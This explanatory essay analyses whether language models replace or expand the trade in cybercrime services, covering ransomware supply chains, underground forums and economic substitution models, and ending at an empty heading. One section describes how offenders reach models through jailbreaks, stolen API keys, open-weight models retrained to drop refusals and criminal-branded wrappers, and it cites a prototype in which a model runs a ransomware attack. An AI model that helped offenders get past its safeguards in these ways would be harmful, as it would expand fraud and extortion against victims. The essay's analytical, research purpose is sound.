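# Do language models replace or increase the trade in cybercrime services?

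## How the trade in cybercrime services works

Cybercrime is crime committed with or against computers, such as email fraud or ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Most offenders don't make everything they use. They buy or rent malware (malicious software), stolen passwords, and servers whose owners ignore complaints from other offenders, and hire people to turn the proceeds into spendable money. Any tool, access or labour that one offender sells or rents to another is a cybercrime service, and police and researchers call the whole trade "cybercrime as a service".

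Since late 2022, offenders have also been able to use language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text and computer code on request. Sellers of cybercrime services charge for some of the same kinds of text and code. Whether these sellers lose customers, gain them or see little change depends a good deal on what they sell.

### From home-made tools to rented services

In the 1980s, hackers usually had to write their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a small, fairly skilled group who met on bulletin boards, the dial-up forerunners of web forums, and broke into corporate and government networks with surprising success. The web drew in many more people in the 1990s. An elite core kept writing tools, while newcomers, or "skids", ran them with little idea of how they worked.

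The tools were awkward to use, and buyers needed help setting them up and running them. A second market grew in customer support, and producers then found that they earned more by selling the tool and the support together. Customers began paying to use programs instead of buying them. Hughes and colleagues describe this change, under way since the 2000s, as something of an industrial transition, in which one group now specialises in breaking into systems, another rents out networks of hijacked computers, and poorly paid staff with almost no technical skill do much of the daily work.

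Crypters are a good example of why renting became more common than buying. A crypter disguises a malicious program so that antivirus software does not recognise it. Antivirus companies soon learn the disguise, and the seller has to renew it, sometimes every 24 to 48 hours. An old crypter is therefore worth very little, and customers are mainly paying for updates. Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, studied 491 threads that members of a large Russian-language forum started between January 2020 and August 2025. They found sellers offering subscription plans, web panels, support staff and free replacements if antivirus software caught the disguise within a guarantee period of a few days. Some customers want more control than a subscription gives them. A few buy the source code outright, and others recruit a hired coder (someone who writes or adapts software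 for another offender for pay) on a monthly salary because they find the public services too slow, too unstable or too widely shared.

Hughes and colleagues point out that new classes of attack rarely come from the underground; academics, security companies and governments find them, and offenders adapt the results. Most offences use ready-made scripts, kits and templates that already circulate cheaply or for free. For many criminal businesses, the obstacle to growth is the tedious work of administration, dealing with customers and cash-out (turning stolen data or access into money that can be spent).

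### One ransomware attack and its suppliers

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with the National Crime Agency in 2023, describes who supplies whom in an attack that begins with stolen passwords. For hundreds or thousands of dollars a month, one offender rents a stealer, which is malware that copies saved passwords and similar data from infected computers. A phishing service spreads the stealer by sending out masses of emails with malicious links or attachments. The stolen data is then sold in bulk at online marketplaces, where a login typically costs less than $100.

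Some of the buyers are initial access brokers, whose work is mostly sorting. A broker picks out the logins that seem to belong to businesses, tests them, estimates how many machines are on each network, and looks up each company's value in public records and commercial databases. The broker then resells the access for thousands of dollars. At this stage the victim usually doesn't know about the access, and in most cases nobody has singled out the victim. The NCSC stresses that attackers gather access on a large scale and only afterwards filter it for victims who might pay.

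The next buyer is the affiliate, who carries out the attack. Affiliates often sign up with a ransomware-as-a-service platform instead of writing their own ransomware. The platform's web portal generates a fresh copy of the program with its own encryption keys. Many platforms also provide a channel for negotiating with the victim and a "leak site" for publishing stolen data if the victim refuses to pay. The affiliate breaks in, frequently with the same software that legitimate system administrators use, and shares the ransom with the platform. According to the NCSC, platforms took about 45% of the ransom until competition between them began to push their share down. In 2025 Qilin, one of the dominant platforms, left its affiliates 80 to 85% of the ransom, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol's annual assessment of cybercrime.

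The supplier and the attacker can be strangers. When an affiliate of the LockBit ransomware platform attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, LockBit's operators at first denied responsibility and admitted it only after working out which of their customers had done it. British law also treats writing and selling ransomware as a separate offence from using it.

All these services need hosting. So-called bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints and court orders, often using chains of sub-leases across several countries, though Europol reports that some criminal networks now buy their own hardware instead. The last stage is cashing out. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, which investigators can often trace, so offenders pass it through mixers, services that pool many customers' coins to hide which payment went where. The mixer Cryptomixer had handled more than €1.3 billion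 in Bitcoin since 2016 when Swiss and German police seized its servers in November 2025. After mixing, offenders still have to move the money through an exchange that makes few checks on its customers.

Fraud against consumers and banks is organised in much the same way. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, sorted nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor anonymity network, into six stages: technical tools, stolen data, methods, forged identity documents, the attack on the bank, and laundering. They don't assume that every fraud goes through all six in order, but the stages attract different people, and 71.6% of the accounts they counted posted in only one. Fraudsters also need phone numbers in bulk, to send messages and open accounts that nobody can trace to them. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians suspected of supplying these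 numbers. The suspects' equipment held 40,000 SIM cards, and customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

Many offenders buy less than this. The group behind the Conti ransomware ran most of the chain in-house, paid its operators a salary plus commission, and kept most of the profits, until its leader apparently left with the wage money. Europol describes closed groups such as Cl0p and Play that write their own malware, host much of their own infrastructure and carry out their own attacks. At the cheap end, small groups use existing ransomware code. One seller listed the source code of a well-known strain for as little as $2,000, and the code of others has leaked. The NCSC adds that writing ransomware is not technically challenging. Ransomware code, at least, was therefore already easy to get and inexpensive before language models arrived.

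### What underground forums are for

Buyers and sellers of cybercrime services cannot take their disputes to court. They rely largely on underground forums instead, which are websites where offenders and hobbyists talk, advertise and build reputations. Some are on the open web and others on anonymity networks.

In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) describe how a market for cybercrime services can fail. A seller of, say, a method for breaking into some product cannot explain how it works without giving it away, so a buyer cannot judge its quality beforehand. Sellers of junk can then undercut sellers of working methods, who give up. Buyers learn to expect junk, and the market fails. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for bad used cars. A second problem is that an anonymous seller can take the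 payment and vanish.

Forums use several methods to discourage cheating. Reputation scores let buyers see how earlier customers fared. Under escrow, a third party, often appointed by the forum, holds the payment until both sides have done what they promised. Members can bring disputes to an arbitrator, who may ban cheats or take away their reputation. Some forums also charge an entry fee or require an existing member to vouch for newcomers, which makes it harder for cheats to come back under a new name. On the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied, moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules and can demand a deposit of $1,000 or more before reopening them. New sellers give away samples in return for public reviews.

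It is hard to measure whether such rules make a difference, because outsiders don't see the deals. Campobasso and colleagues tested this indirectly by searching 23 forums for 836 aliases of cybercriminals whom the authorities had indicted between 2011 and 2021. They counted a forum as successful if one of these people had used it to sell the product or service that led to their arrest. Successful forums were more likely to have administrators who stayed out of the trading, checked their sellers and earned a steady income from running the forum. However, the test counts a forum as a failure if its sellers have never been caught, and the researchers treat their statistics only as a guide for discussion. A well-run forum is also not necessarily a safe place to buy. Experienced members of the forum in the crypter study thought that most crypter sellers were frauds or sold products of unacceptable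 quality.

Forums police transactions, and Europol also lists tutorials, recruitment and the vetting of new members among their functions. After police close one forum, its users regroup within weeks, increasingly in smaller, invitation-only spaces. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value the social ties and identity that come with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself, which would make a forum hard to replace with a program that only answers questions. In *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders*, a survey of English-language forums for the security company Trend Micro, Hilt and Fuentes found that many advertisers now send buyers to the messaging service Telegram to complete the deal.

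### Four routes to a language model

An offender who wants to use a language model can open an ordinary account, use a stolen or resold one, run a model on their own computer, or buy a chatbot marketed to criminals.

The ordinary account gives access to a mainstream model, a general model from a legitimate company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Much of the evidence suggests that this is how offenders usually get access to language models. Researchers at the technology company Cisco studied records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including their prompts to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. They found that people of all skill levels worked mostly with closed commercial models, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Hackers who are more careful with their records may work differently. But Hughes and colleagues, who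 studied material from forums and chat channels, also found that offenders mostly adopted mainstream products.

Providers of these models use safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that flag suspicious requests or answers), and close the accounts of people they catch. Google describes using all three kinds of measure to protect its Gemini models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request, or otherwise manipulating a model, so that it answers something its safeguards should have made it refuse. Offenders share jailbreaks for free and also sell them.

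Sources disagree about how well the safeguards work. Axios reports that the hackers in Cisco's records got around them easily, whereas Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging signs that safeguards were holding back new forms of harm. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since the exposed records show people who were already using a model, while a forum also includes people who got little out of one. Much of what offenders ask for is also ordinary programming, which contains nothing for a safeguard to detect.

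People who buy stolen or resold accounts can use the same mainstream models under somebody else's name or at a discount. Hilt and Fuentes found monthly access to ChatGPT, Claude and similar services from $3 in listings from 2024. More recently, the security companies ReliaQuest and Rapid7 have described a wider market in discounted premium subscriptions and hijacked API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Both companies sell protection against such threats, so they have some interest in making the market look large.

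Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machine. No provider can see their requests or cut off their access, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. This takes hardware and some technical effort. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, 2025) found that forum members help each other by sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to the models that criminals sell.

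Criminal-branded models are chatbots that their sellers advertise to offenders as free of restrictions. The best known, WormGPT, went on public sale in June 2023. Its seller closed it that August because of unwanted press attention, and a series of imitators followed. Some of these products are wrappers, which pass the user's requests to someone else's model and return the answers under their own brand, so a customer may be using a mainstream model without knowing it.

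How offenders get access to a language model matters for the trade because it determines whom they pay. The money for an ordinary subscription goes to a technology company, and an open-weight model may cost no more than the computer that runs it. But people who buy a stolen account or a chatbot marketed to criminals are paying another offender, so they are buying a cybercrime service.

People who study the trade disagree about how language models affect it. Some say models displace services, because an offender with a capable model on his own machine no longer needs, as the security company Flashpoint puts it, to talk to developers or buy access on forums. Others say models expand the trade by bringing in people who could not have taken part before and who still need to buy whatever the model cannot give them. Hughes and colleagues hold that models have so far changed little, because most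 offenders already had ready-made tools that worked and the business around those tools has stayed much the same.

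## What makes a model a substitute or a complement

A language model is a substitute for a cybercrime service if offenders buy less of the service as models get cheaper, and a complement if they buy more. Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy of one thing when the price of another rises by 1%. The elasticity is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

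An offender who uses a model pays for a monthly subscription and also spends time checking what the model wrote and rewording requests that it refused. A better model saves some of that time. So a model that does twice as much useful work for the same money and effort counts as a model at half the price.

A model and a hired coder aren't necessarily substitutes in the economic sense just because both can write a script. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* explains why, using teenage and adult workers who can do the same jobs. If teenage wages fall, employers replace some adults with teenagers. But their costs also fall, so competition pushes them to cut prices, they sell more, and they need more workers of every age. Adult employment can therefore rise or fall. Economists use the terms gross substitutes and gross complements to describe the combined effect, which is the one a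 seller notices.

### Why cheaper crime can mean more purchases

A fraudster might pay a coder to build fake login pages. When models get cheaper, he builds some of the pages with a model and hires the coder for fewer hours, which economists call the substitution effect. But each fraud campaign now costs less, so more campaigns are worth running. The scale effect is the extra demand for services that follows as he runs more campaigns and other people start their own, since each one needs hosting, cash-out and perhaps a few hours of a coder's time.

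The economist William Stanley Jevons similarly observed in 1865 that more efficient use of a resource can raise its total consumption. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary jobs. Automation raises demand for an occupation if customers buy much more when prices fall and technology cannot easily replace the workers. People usually cite this as a reason for optimism about jobs, but in cybercrime the extra output means more victims.

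### The formula and two worked cases

John Hicks published a formula for how substitution and scale combine in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. Economists have refined it since, and Chirinko and Mallick (2011), in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*, were still correcting Hicks's version almost eighty years later. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, gives a simple form for two inputs, which draws on work by R. G. D. Allen from 1938. Put in terms of cybercrime, it uses these quantities:

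- s is the share of an operation's total cost that goes on the model.
- σ (sigma) is the ease of replacing the service with the model. If the model becomes 1% cheaper relative to the service, and the number of offences stays the same, offenders raise their use of the model relative to the service by σ%.
- η (eta) is the response of crime to its cost. If an offence becomes 1% cheaper to commit, the number of offences rises by η%.

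The elasticity of demand for the service with respect to the model's price is then

s(σ − η)

To see why, suppose the model's price falls by 1%. Offenders then use more of the model and s × σ% less of the service in each operation. The share s matters because an operation that hardly uses the model has little to shift to it. The cost of each operation also falls by s%, so the number of operations rises by s × η%, and purchases of the service rise with it. The net fall in purchases of the service is s(σ − η)%.

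Whether the model is a substitute or a complement therefore depends only on which of σ and η is larger. The model's share of costs changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

In two invented cases, the model accounts for a fifth of the operation's cost (s = 0.2) and its price falls by 10%, which makes the whole operation 2% cheaper.

In the first case σ is 1.5 and η is 0.5, so the model replaces the service fairly easily and the volume of crime doesn't respond much to cost. Each operation uses 3% less of the service and the number of operations rises by 1%, so demand for the service falls by 2% and the model is a substitute.

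In the second case σ is 0.3 and η is 1.5. The model can replace little of the service, and cheaper crime leads to much more crime. Each operation uses 0.6% less of the service, but there are 3% more operations, so demand for the service rises by 2.4% and the model is a complement.

Some economists draw the line between substitutes and complements at σ = 1, as *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) does in its model of labour markets in developing countries. The formula gives the same line if η is exactly 1, but there is no particular reason to expect that for crime.

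Estimates of σ and η are hard to find. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites an estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for σ between capital and labour in the United States, but notes that it covers traditional equipment, not AI. Scale effects are even harder to estimate, according to *Labor Demand Elasticities*, so most studies of how one input's price affects demand for another assume that output stays the same. That assumption would be a serious flaw in a study of cybercrime, because people who expect models to expand the trade are making a claim about η.

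### Where the assumptions strain

Hamermesh's formula assumes, among other things, constant returns to scale, meaning that an offender who doubles everything he uses commits twice as many successful offences. Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, explains constant returns as a stand-in for the long run, when there is time to copy a working process along with all its inputs. The assumption fits mass phishing fairly well but fits a ransomware platform badly, because the platform's developers write the program once and rent it to any number of affiliates.

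The formula also assumes competition. In an ordinary market, rivals force a firm to pass its savings on to customers, who then buy more. A fraudster has no such customers, so he keeps the saving. Crime grows only if the higher profit leads him or somebody else to commit more offences, and the number of people left to defraud may limit that.

A further assumption is that buyers can get more of any input without driving up its price. If sellers of a service are scarce, extra demand mostly raises its price.

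Finally, the formula describes small changes, and the arrival of ChatGPT was a large one. Before language models were on sale, offenders spent nothing on them, so s was zero and the formula predicts no effect from a price cut of any size. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, a paper about measuring the cost of living, deals with a similar problem by giving a product that doesn't exist yet a "virtual" price at which nobody would buy it. Under this approach, a model's price fell at launch from its virtual price to a few dollars a month, or to zero.

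In the first invented case, suppose σ stays at 1.5 at every price and the model goes from being unavailable to making up 20% of costs. The cost of an operation falls by 36%. Offenders carry out a quarter more operations, but each one uses only about half as much of the service as before, so total demand for the service also falls by 36%. The later 10% price cut reduced it by only 2%.

In the second case, σ cannot be 0.3 at every price. If it were, every operation would need a model, and nobody could have committed the offence before models existed. So σ must be higher at the prices where offenders are first deciding whether to use a model, which makes the response to ChatGPT's release a poor guide to how each later, cheaper model affects the trade.

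### Why the answer differs between services

In lawful freelance markets, the effect can vary widely with the kind of work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than three million job postings from a large freelancing platform into 116 groups of skills and compared demand before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand for writing, translation and other work that a model could plausibly replace fell by 20 to 50% relative to the expected trend, and the fall was sharpest for jobs of one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but demand for the 59 groups of skills classified in advance as complementary to language models did not change significantly overall. It is evidently hard to tell from the nature of a task whether cheaper models will bring in more work. The data end in September 2023, and coding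 tools have improved a great deal since.

Most cybercrimes also use more than two inputs, so Hamermesh gives each pair of inputs its own σ, which can be negative if the two are useful mainly in combination. Within one operation, s and η are the same for every service, so any difference between services comes from σ.

Hired coders probably have the highest σ, at least for routine work, because a model produces what they sell. But coders can use models too. Hughes and colleagues found that models were mostly replacing copied code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely for people who already had skills. A coder who works faster with a model can charge less, so his customers may have no reason to leave.

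Ready-made tools are harder to classify. A model can write a script much like the ones in circulation, which suggests a high σ. But if a script is free and already works, the buyer saves little by using a model instead. Hughes and colleagues report that low-skilled offenders got little out of vibe coding (describing software to a model and paying little attention to the code it writes) compared with using scripts that others had already made. A model may also help someone adapt a ready-made script they couldn't otherwise use, which makes the two complements.

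Hosting is a simpler case because a model can help someone set up a server but cannot supply one whose owner ignores court orders. This puts σ close to zero, so the formula reduces to roughly −s × η, which is negative whenever cheaper crime leads to more crime. Demand for hosting should then rise with the number of offences.

Cash-out also requires something a model cannot replace, a person with a bank account, but the supply of these people matters as well. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) examines how thieves emptied American bank accounts using money mules, people who receive stolen money into their own accounts and pass it on for a commission, often without knowing where it came from. In the paper's example, a mule receives $100, keeps $10 and sends $90 abroad by a transfer that the bank cannot reverse. When the victim complains, the bank takes back the full $100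 and the mule loses $90. Once somebody notices the theft, the thief has to recruit another mule.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that fraud was limited by a shortage of mules, while stolen passwords were plentiful. This would explain why a stolen login sold for only about 5% of the money in the account. It would also explain why 40% of phishing attacks in 2007 targeted PayPal, while less than 1% targeted the four largest American investment firms combined. Those firms held far more money, but it was much harder to get out.

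If the 2010 analysis is right, a model that makes passwords cheaper to steal adds very little fraud, because thieves already had more passwords than they could use. Extra demand for mules would mostly raise what mules and their recruiters can charge. Many offenders now collect cryptocurrency and never need a mule's bank account, but whoever controls the scarcest step in an operation still stands to gain when the other steps get cheaper. A model might benefit cash-out sellers most by helping them find recruits.

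### Entry cost and running cost

So far the cost of an offence has meant its running cost, which is what an established offender pays for each additional offence. A newcomer also faces an entry cost, which is the money, skill and contacts needed before a first offence can succeed. A model can greatly change one of these costs while barely affecting the other.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model runs the attack. One complete run used about 23,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that providers charge for) and cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices. The paper argues that such a system could do without much of the staff and infrastructure that ransomware groups have needed, and would make it profitable to attack victims who used to be too small. This suggests a low entry cost and a high η.

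The same figure also suggests that further cuts in the model's price would matter very little. For an attacker who buys access from a broker, the $0.70 would be less than a thousandth of the total cost. With s that small, halving the price would change almost nothing, whatever σ and η are. The ability to run an attack without a team could matter more, but that is a change in entry cost.

A model can also make it easier to become a seller. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 and found that the effect of automation depended on which tasks it removed. Computers took over much of the harder work of inventory clerks, such as computing prices, and left them with counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, and the number of clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43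 after inflation. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and kept the ones that needed training. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Thompson told MIT Sloan, the business school, that satellite navigation had replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which lowered wages and led to many more drivers.

By this reasoning, a model that does the hard part of a hired coder's job should bring in more sellers and push prices down. If it does only the routine part, and customers still need someone who can get past the latest antivirus update, fewer sellers should be able to do the remaining work, and those who can should earn more.

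The comparison is limited because Autor and Thompson assume that workers have to perform all the tasks in an occupation that machines haven't taken over, whereas offenders can buy the parts they are bad at. Before language models, newcomers with money could already get started without programming skill, so a model that replaces this skill most helps people who had neither the skill nor the money. Once they get started, they reach the same bottlenecks as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues use an account in which a new kind of cybercrime first has to get past barriers to entry and only later runs into the bottlenecks that stop it growing. If more people get past the barriers to entry, more people could simply end up competing for hosting or mules.

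### What each answer predicts

Researchers cannot observe σ and η in the underground, but they can look for signs in prices, requests for services, and the numbers of sellers and offenders. No single sign is enough. Prices fall when customers leave, but also when sellers use models to cut their costs. Requests fall if customers leave, but should hold steady or rise if sellers cut their costs. Requests can also fall because the police have closed a forum.

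The number of sellers can also be misleading. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, followed a legitimate freelancing platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the work most exposed to ChatGPT, job postings fell by more than the number of freelancers looking for jobs, so each job drew more bids. Competition rose most in programming, because ChatGPT helped freelancers from other fields move into it even as demand fell. A cybercrime forum could likewise have plenty of people offering to write code while paid work is disappearing.

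Two scenarios from Hughes and colleagues show how the signs can combine. In "vibercrime", offenders adopt models piecemeal and the structure of the trade stays the same, but newcomers produce a glut of poor products and a single skilled coder can maintain far more projects. In the "stand-alone complex", software automates most of a criminal group's work, and operators compete harder for hosting and infected machines. The second scenario would hurt hired coders but benefit hosting providers, so it makes sense to apply the predictions below to one service at a time.

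| Answer | Prices | Number of requests | Number of sellers | Number of offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models displace services | Fall | Fall | Falls, but more slowly than requests | Steady or rising, with each offender buying less |
| Models expand the trade | Rise where sellers are scarce; otherwise steady | Rises, most of all for what models cannot supply | Rises | Rises, with many newcomers |
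| Models change little | Follow their earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend |

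## The case that models displace paid services

Vaibhav Garg and Jayati Dev make the economic case for displacement in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (2024). They first argue that better defences have made cybercrime harder, so an attack now takes more skills than one person usually has. Offenders therefore specialise and buy from each other.

But every additional supplier can also let the others down, so a group has a reason to do more of the work itself. Until recently, it often lacked the skills. Language models provide some of those skills, and Garg and Dev expect groups to bring work such as answering victims' questions in-house, reducing demand for paid services much as computers reduced demand for typists. The groups that do this should have more reliable products and attract more customers. Eventually, a few large organisations would sell a full range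 of model-based tools and infrastructure, and most other groups would be their customers.

So even if Garg and Dev are right, offenders won't stop buying services. Independent specialists would lose some customers to models and the rest to bigger sellers.

Garg and Dev argue from reasoning, without measurements. They call their article a position paper and leave experiments and mathematical models to future work, and later formal models don't really fill the gap. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, and AI raises the chance of success for a given cost. But this attacker is a single actor with no suppliers to replace. WEIS, an annual workshop on the economics of information security, lists 20 papers in its *Accepted Papers* (2026). Only the one by Hughes and colleagues is about AI and the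 organisation of cybercrime, and it mainly studies forum posts. Economists have, however, modelled similar decisions in lawful firms.

### Do offenders buy because they lack skills?

Garg and Dev's first step is weaker if offenders often buy for other reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) summarises a workshop in which experts discussed how AI might change the risk from ransomware. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is persuading a ransomware platform to accept you, rather than anything technical. A model doesn't help with that, or with meeting requirements such as the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit asked for.

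Others thought that newcomers might skip the platforms and use old ransomware code that anyone can download. A model could help them adapt the code, so displacement is more plausible in this case.

### Suppliers as points of failure

If an operation needs three independent suppliers and each delivers 90% of the time, all three deliver only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Replacing one supplier with a model makes the operation more reliable only if the model works more than 90% of the time. A model that works 95% of the time raises the figure to 77%, while one that works 70% of the time lowers it to 57%.

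An offender may still accept a less reliable model because it is cheaper. Suppose an operation needs three suppliers, each of whom delivers 90% of the time and charges $100 whether or not he delivers. If success brings in $1,000, the average profit is $429. Replacing one supplier with a model that costs $5 gives the same profit if the model works 78% of the time. If success brings in $10,000, the model has to work 89% of the time to match the profit with three suppliers. By this reasoning, models should displace suppliers first in low-value, high-volume fraud, where a failure loses little money.

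A buyer can also guard against an unreliable supplier by keeping a second one in reserve. If he turns to a second, equally good supplier whenever the first fails, that step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole operation 80% of the time. A model would have to work 99% of the time to match this. But the reserve only helps if the buyer notices the failure in time and the two suppliers don't fail together. Two sellers who rent servers from the same host could both disappear in one police raid.

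Garg and Dev use a model from the economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* rather than multiplying probabilities. In Varian's model, the programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running each gain something if it works, and each decides how much effort to put in. In the case that Garg and Dev apply to suppliers, the system is only as good as its weakest part, so nobody gains by trying harder than the person who tries least. Suppose that two suppliers would each aim for 90% reliability on their own, and a third would settle for 70%. The operation then reaches 70%. Replacing one of the better two with a perfect language model changes nothing, while replacing the third raises the operation to 90%.

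In this model, more suppliers make an operation less reliable only because a larger group is more likely to include a bad one. Varian shows that the number of suppliers makes no difference if they are all the same. An offender who has found good suppliers therefore has little reason, at least on grounds of reliability, to replace them with a language model. Someone who buys from strangers has more reason to do so.

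*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models ordinary work as a set of tasks in which the quality of each multiplies the quality of the others. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks and does them better. An offender who no longer has to brief a coder and chase him for results might likewise do his own part better, so a language model could help even if it works slightly less than 90% of the time.

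However, Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating some of a worker's tasks can raise their income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Cheaper stolen passwords would benefit money mules in a similar way.

The order of the steps may matter too. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as a single "chain". A firm may leave a step in the middle of a chain to AI even though a person would do it better. So two jobs with the same number of steps that suit AI can benefit from it by very different amounts, depending on whether those steps are next to each other.

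Initial access brokers, who turn bulk stolen logins into access worth thousands of dollars, seem exposed by this measure. They pick out the logins that belong to businesses and look up what each company is worth, two neighbouring steps that mostly involve sorting information. A buyer who took over this sorting would still need to get the stolen logins from another seller.

### The cost of dealing with other offenders

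Even when a supplier delivers, the buyer has to spend time finding him, checking him and waiting for him, on top of paying his price. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because doing work internally is sometimes cheaper than arranging it through the market. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, applied this argument to cybercrime.

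Some of the prices reported in research on open chat channels, where people sold stolen card numbers and bank logins, seem implausible. In one exchange, 40,000 accounts supposedly containing $10 million were valued at less than $500. One explanation is that the channels were full of "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing. Buyers also couldn't tell whether a seller had already sold the same login to other people, and some phishing kits secretly sent the stolen data back to their author.

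Herley and Florêncio describe the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every transaction. If one seller in five is a ripper, buyers pay an average of $125 for each $100 service that works. People who belong to a gang or deal repeatedly with partners they know avoid the tax and make more money, which leaves the open channels to beginners and the people who cheat them.

Forums have since developed escrow and arbitration, but cheating remains common. *Cybercriminals Scam Each Other Out of Millions of Dollars* (2022), by the security company Sophos, examined about 600 scams on three forums over 12 months. The victims lost more than $2.5 million, and prominent ransomware groups were among those involved. Claims ranged from $2 to $160,000. The average was roughly $4,000, but the median was between $200 and $600 depending on the forum, according to The Record's *On hacking forums even the scammers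 aren't safe*. The figures cover only the scams that Sophos examined, and nobody knows the forums' total turnover, so it is hard to say what share of the trade is lost to scams.

An offender with an ordinary subscription to a mainstream model avoids many of the problems of buying criminal services. The company behind the model is unlikely to vanish with the money, and answers arrive in seconds, while some crypter customers complain of slow service. A hired coder may also inform on his customer after an arrest.

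On the other hand, the model's provider may log conversations and report them to the police, which few hired coders would do voluntarily. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to monitor users, and that forum members know this. Open-weight models avoid this problem. In one 30-day period, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 22 million downloads of models labelled as lacking safeguards, although most of the people downloading them may have nothing to do with crime.

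Scammers also follow demand. Hughes and colleagues have seen a notable increase in scams on forums since January 2026, generally by people pretending to resell access to Claude. An offender who gets a model from another offender therefore runs the same risk of being cheated as when buying other services.

The saving is probably largest for people with no contacts. Established groups had already reduced the tax by working with partners they knew, as Herley and Florêncio argued long before language models were available. This weakens the case for displacement, since these groups likely account for much of the money in the trade.

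### When making is cheaper than buying

Even if models make it cheaper for offenders to do the work themselves, they may also make it cheaper to buy. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, set out this problem for companies that can either hire their own lawyers or pay a law firm. A company that does the work itself pays a fixed cost F each year to keep up the necessary knowledge and oversight, plus a cost c for each piece of work. Otherwise it pays an outside price p for each piece. If p is higher than c, doing the work in-house pays once the company needs at least

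F / (p − c)

pieces a year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraud group needs fake login pages. Keeping up the skills to make them costs $2,000 a year, each page costs $20 to make, and a hired coder charges $100 per page. The group saves money by making its own pages if it needs more than 25 a year. If a model halves both of the group's costs, to $1,000 and $10, the threshold falls to about 11 pages, and more groups will do the work themselves. But if the coder also uses a model and cuts his price to $30, the threshold rises to 50, and fewer groups will make their own pages than before models arrived.

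*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) summarises the work of the economist Oliver Williamson, who considered not only volume but also how specialised the work is and how hard it is to specify and monitor. Research on business software has broadly supported the prediction that companies build what is specific to them and buy what is generic. A crypter is generic and needs constant renewal, so most offenders will probably keep renting one, but they would probably write a message aimed at one particular victim themselves.

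In law, people and companies have responded differently to models. Zhang and colleagues found that somebody had no lawyer in 16.8% of American federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding those brought by prisoners, after the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and estimated a relative rise of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. But companies showed no clear shift towards doing their own legal work. The share of privately employed lawyers who worked outside the legal industry was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024.

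If cybercrime followed the same pattern, lone offenders would drop their suppliers before organised groups did, but Garg and Dev expect organised groups to do so first. Some of the people who now represent themselves would otherwise have had no case, so lawyers did not lose them as customers. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. The comparison with cybercrime is loose, since companies' reasons for keeping outside lawyers, such as confidentiality and long relationships, apply differently to offenders. The researchers also work for a company that sells AI benchmarks, including legal ones.

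On the fraud forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied, a small number of users connect the different stages of fraud and produce most of the useful content. Generative AI has so far spread through these same users and has not changed how the stages fit together. This is a little evidence that groups are not already absorbing their suppliers, although a public forum might not show work that a group has taken in-house.

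### From a few large sellers to a gang in a box

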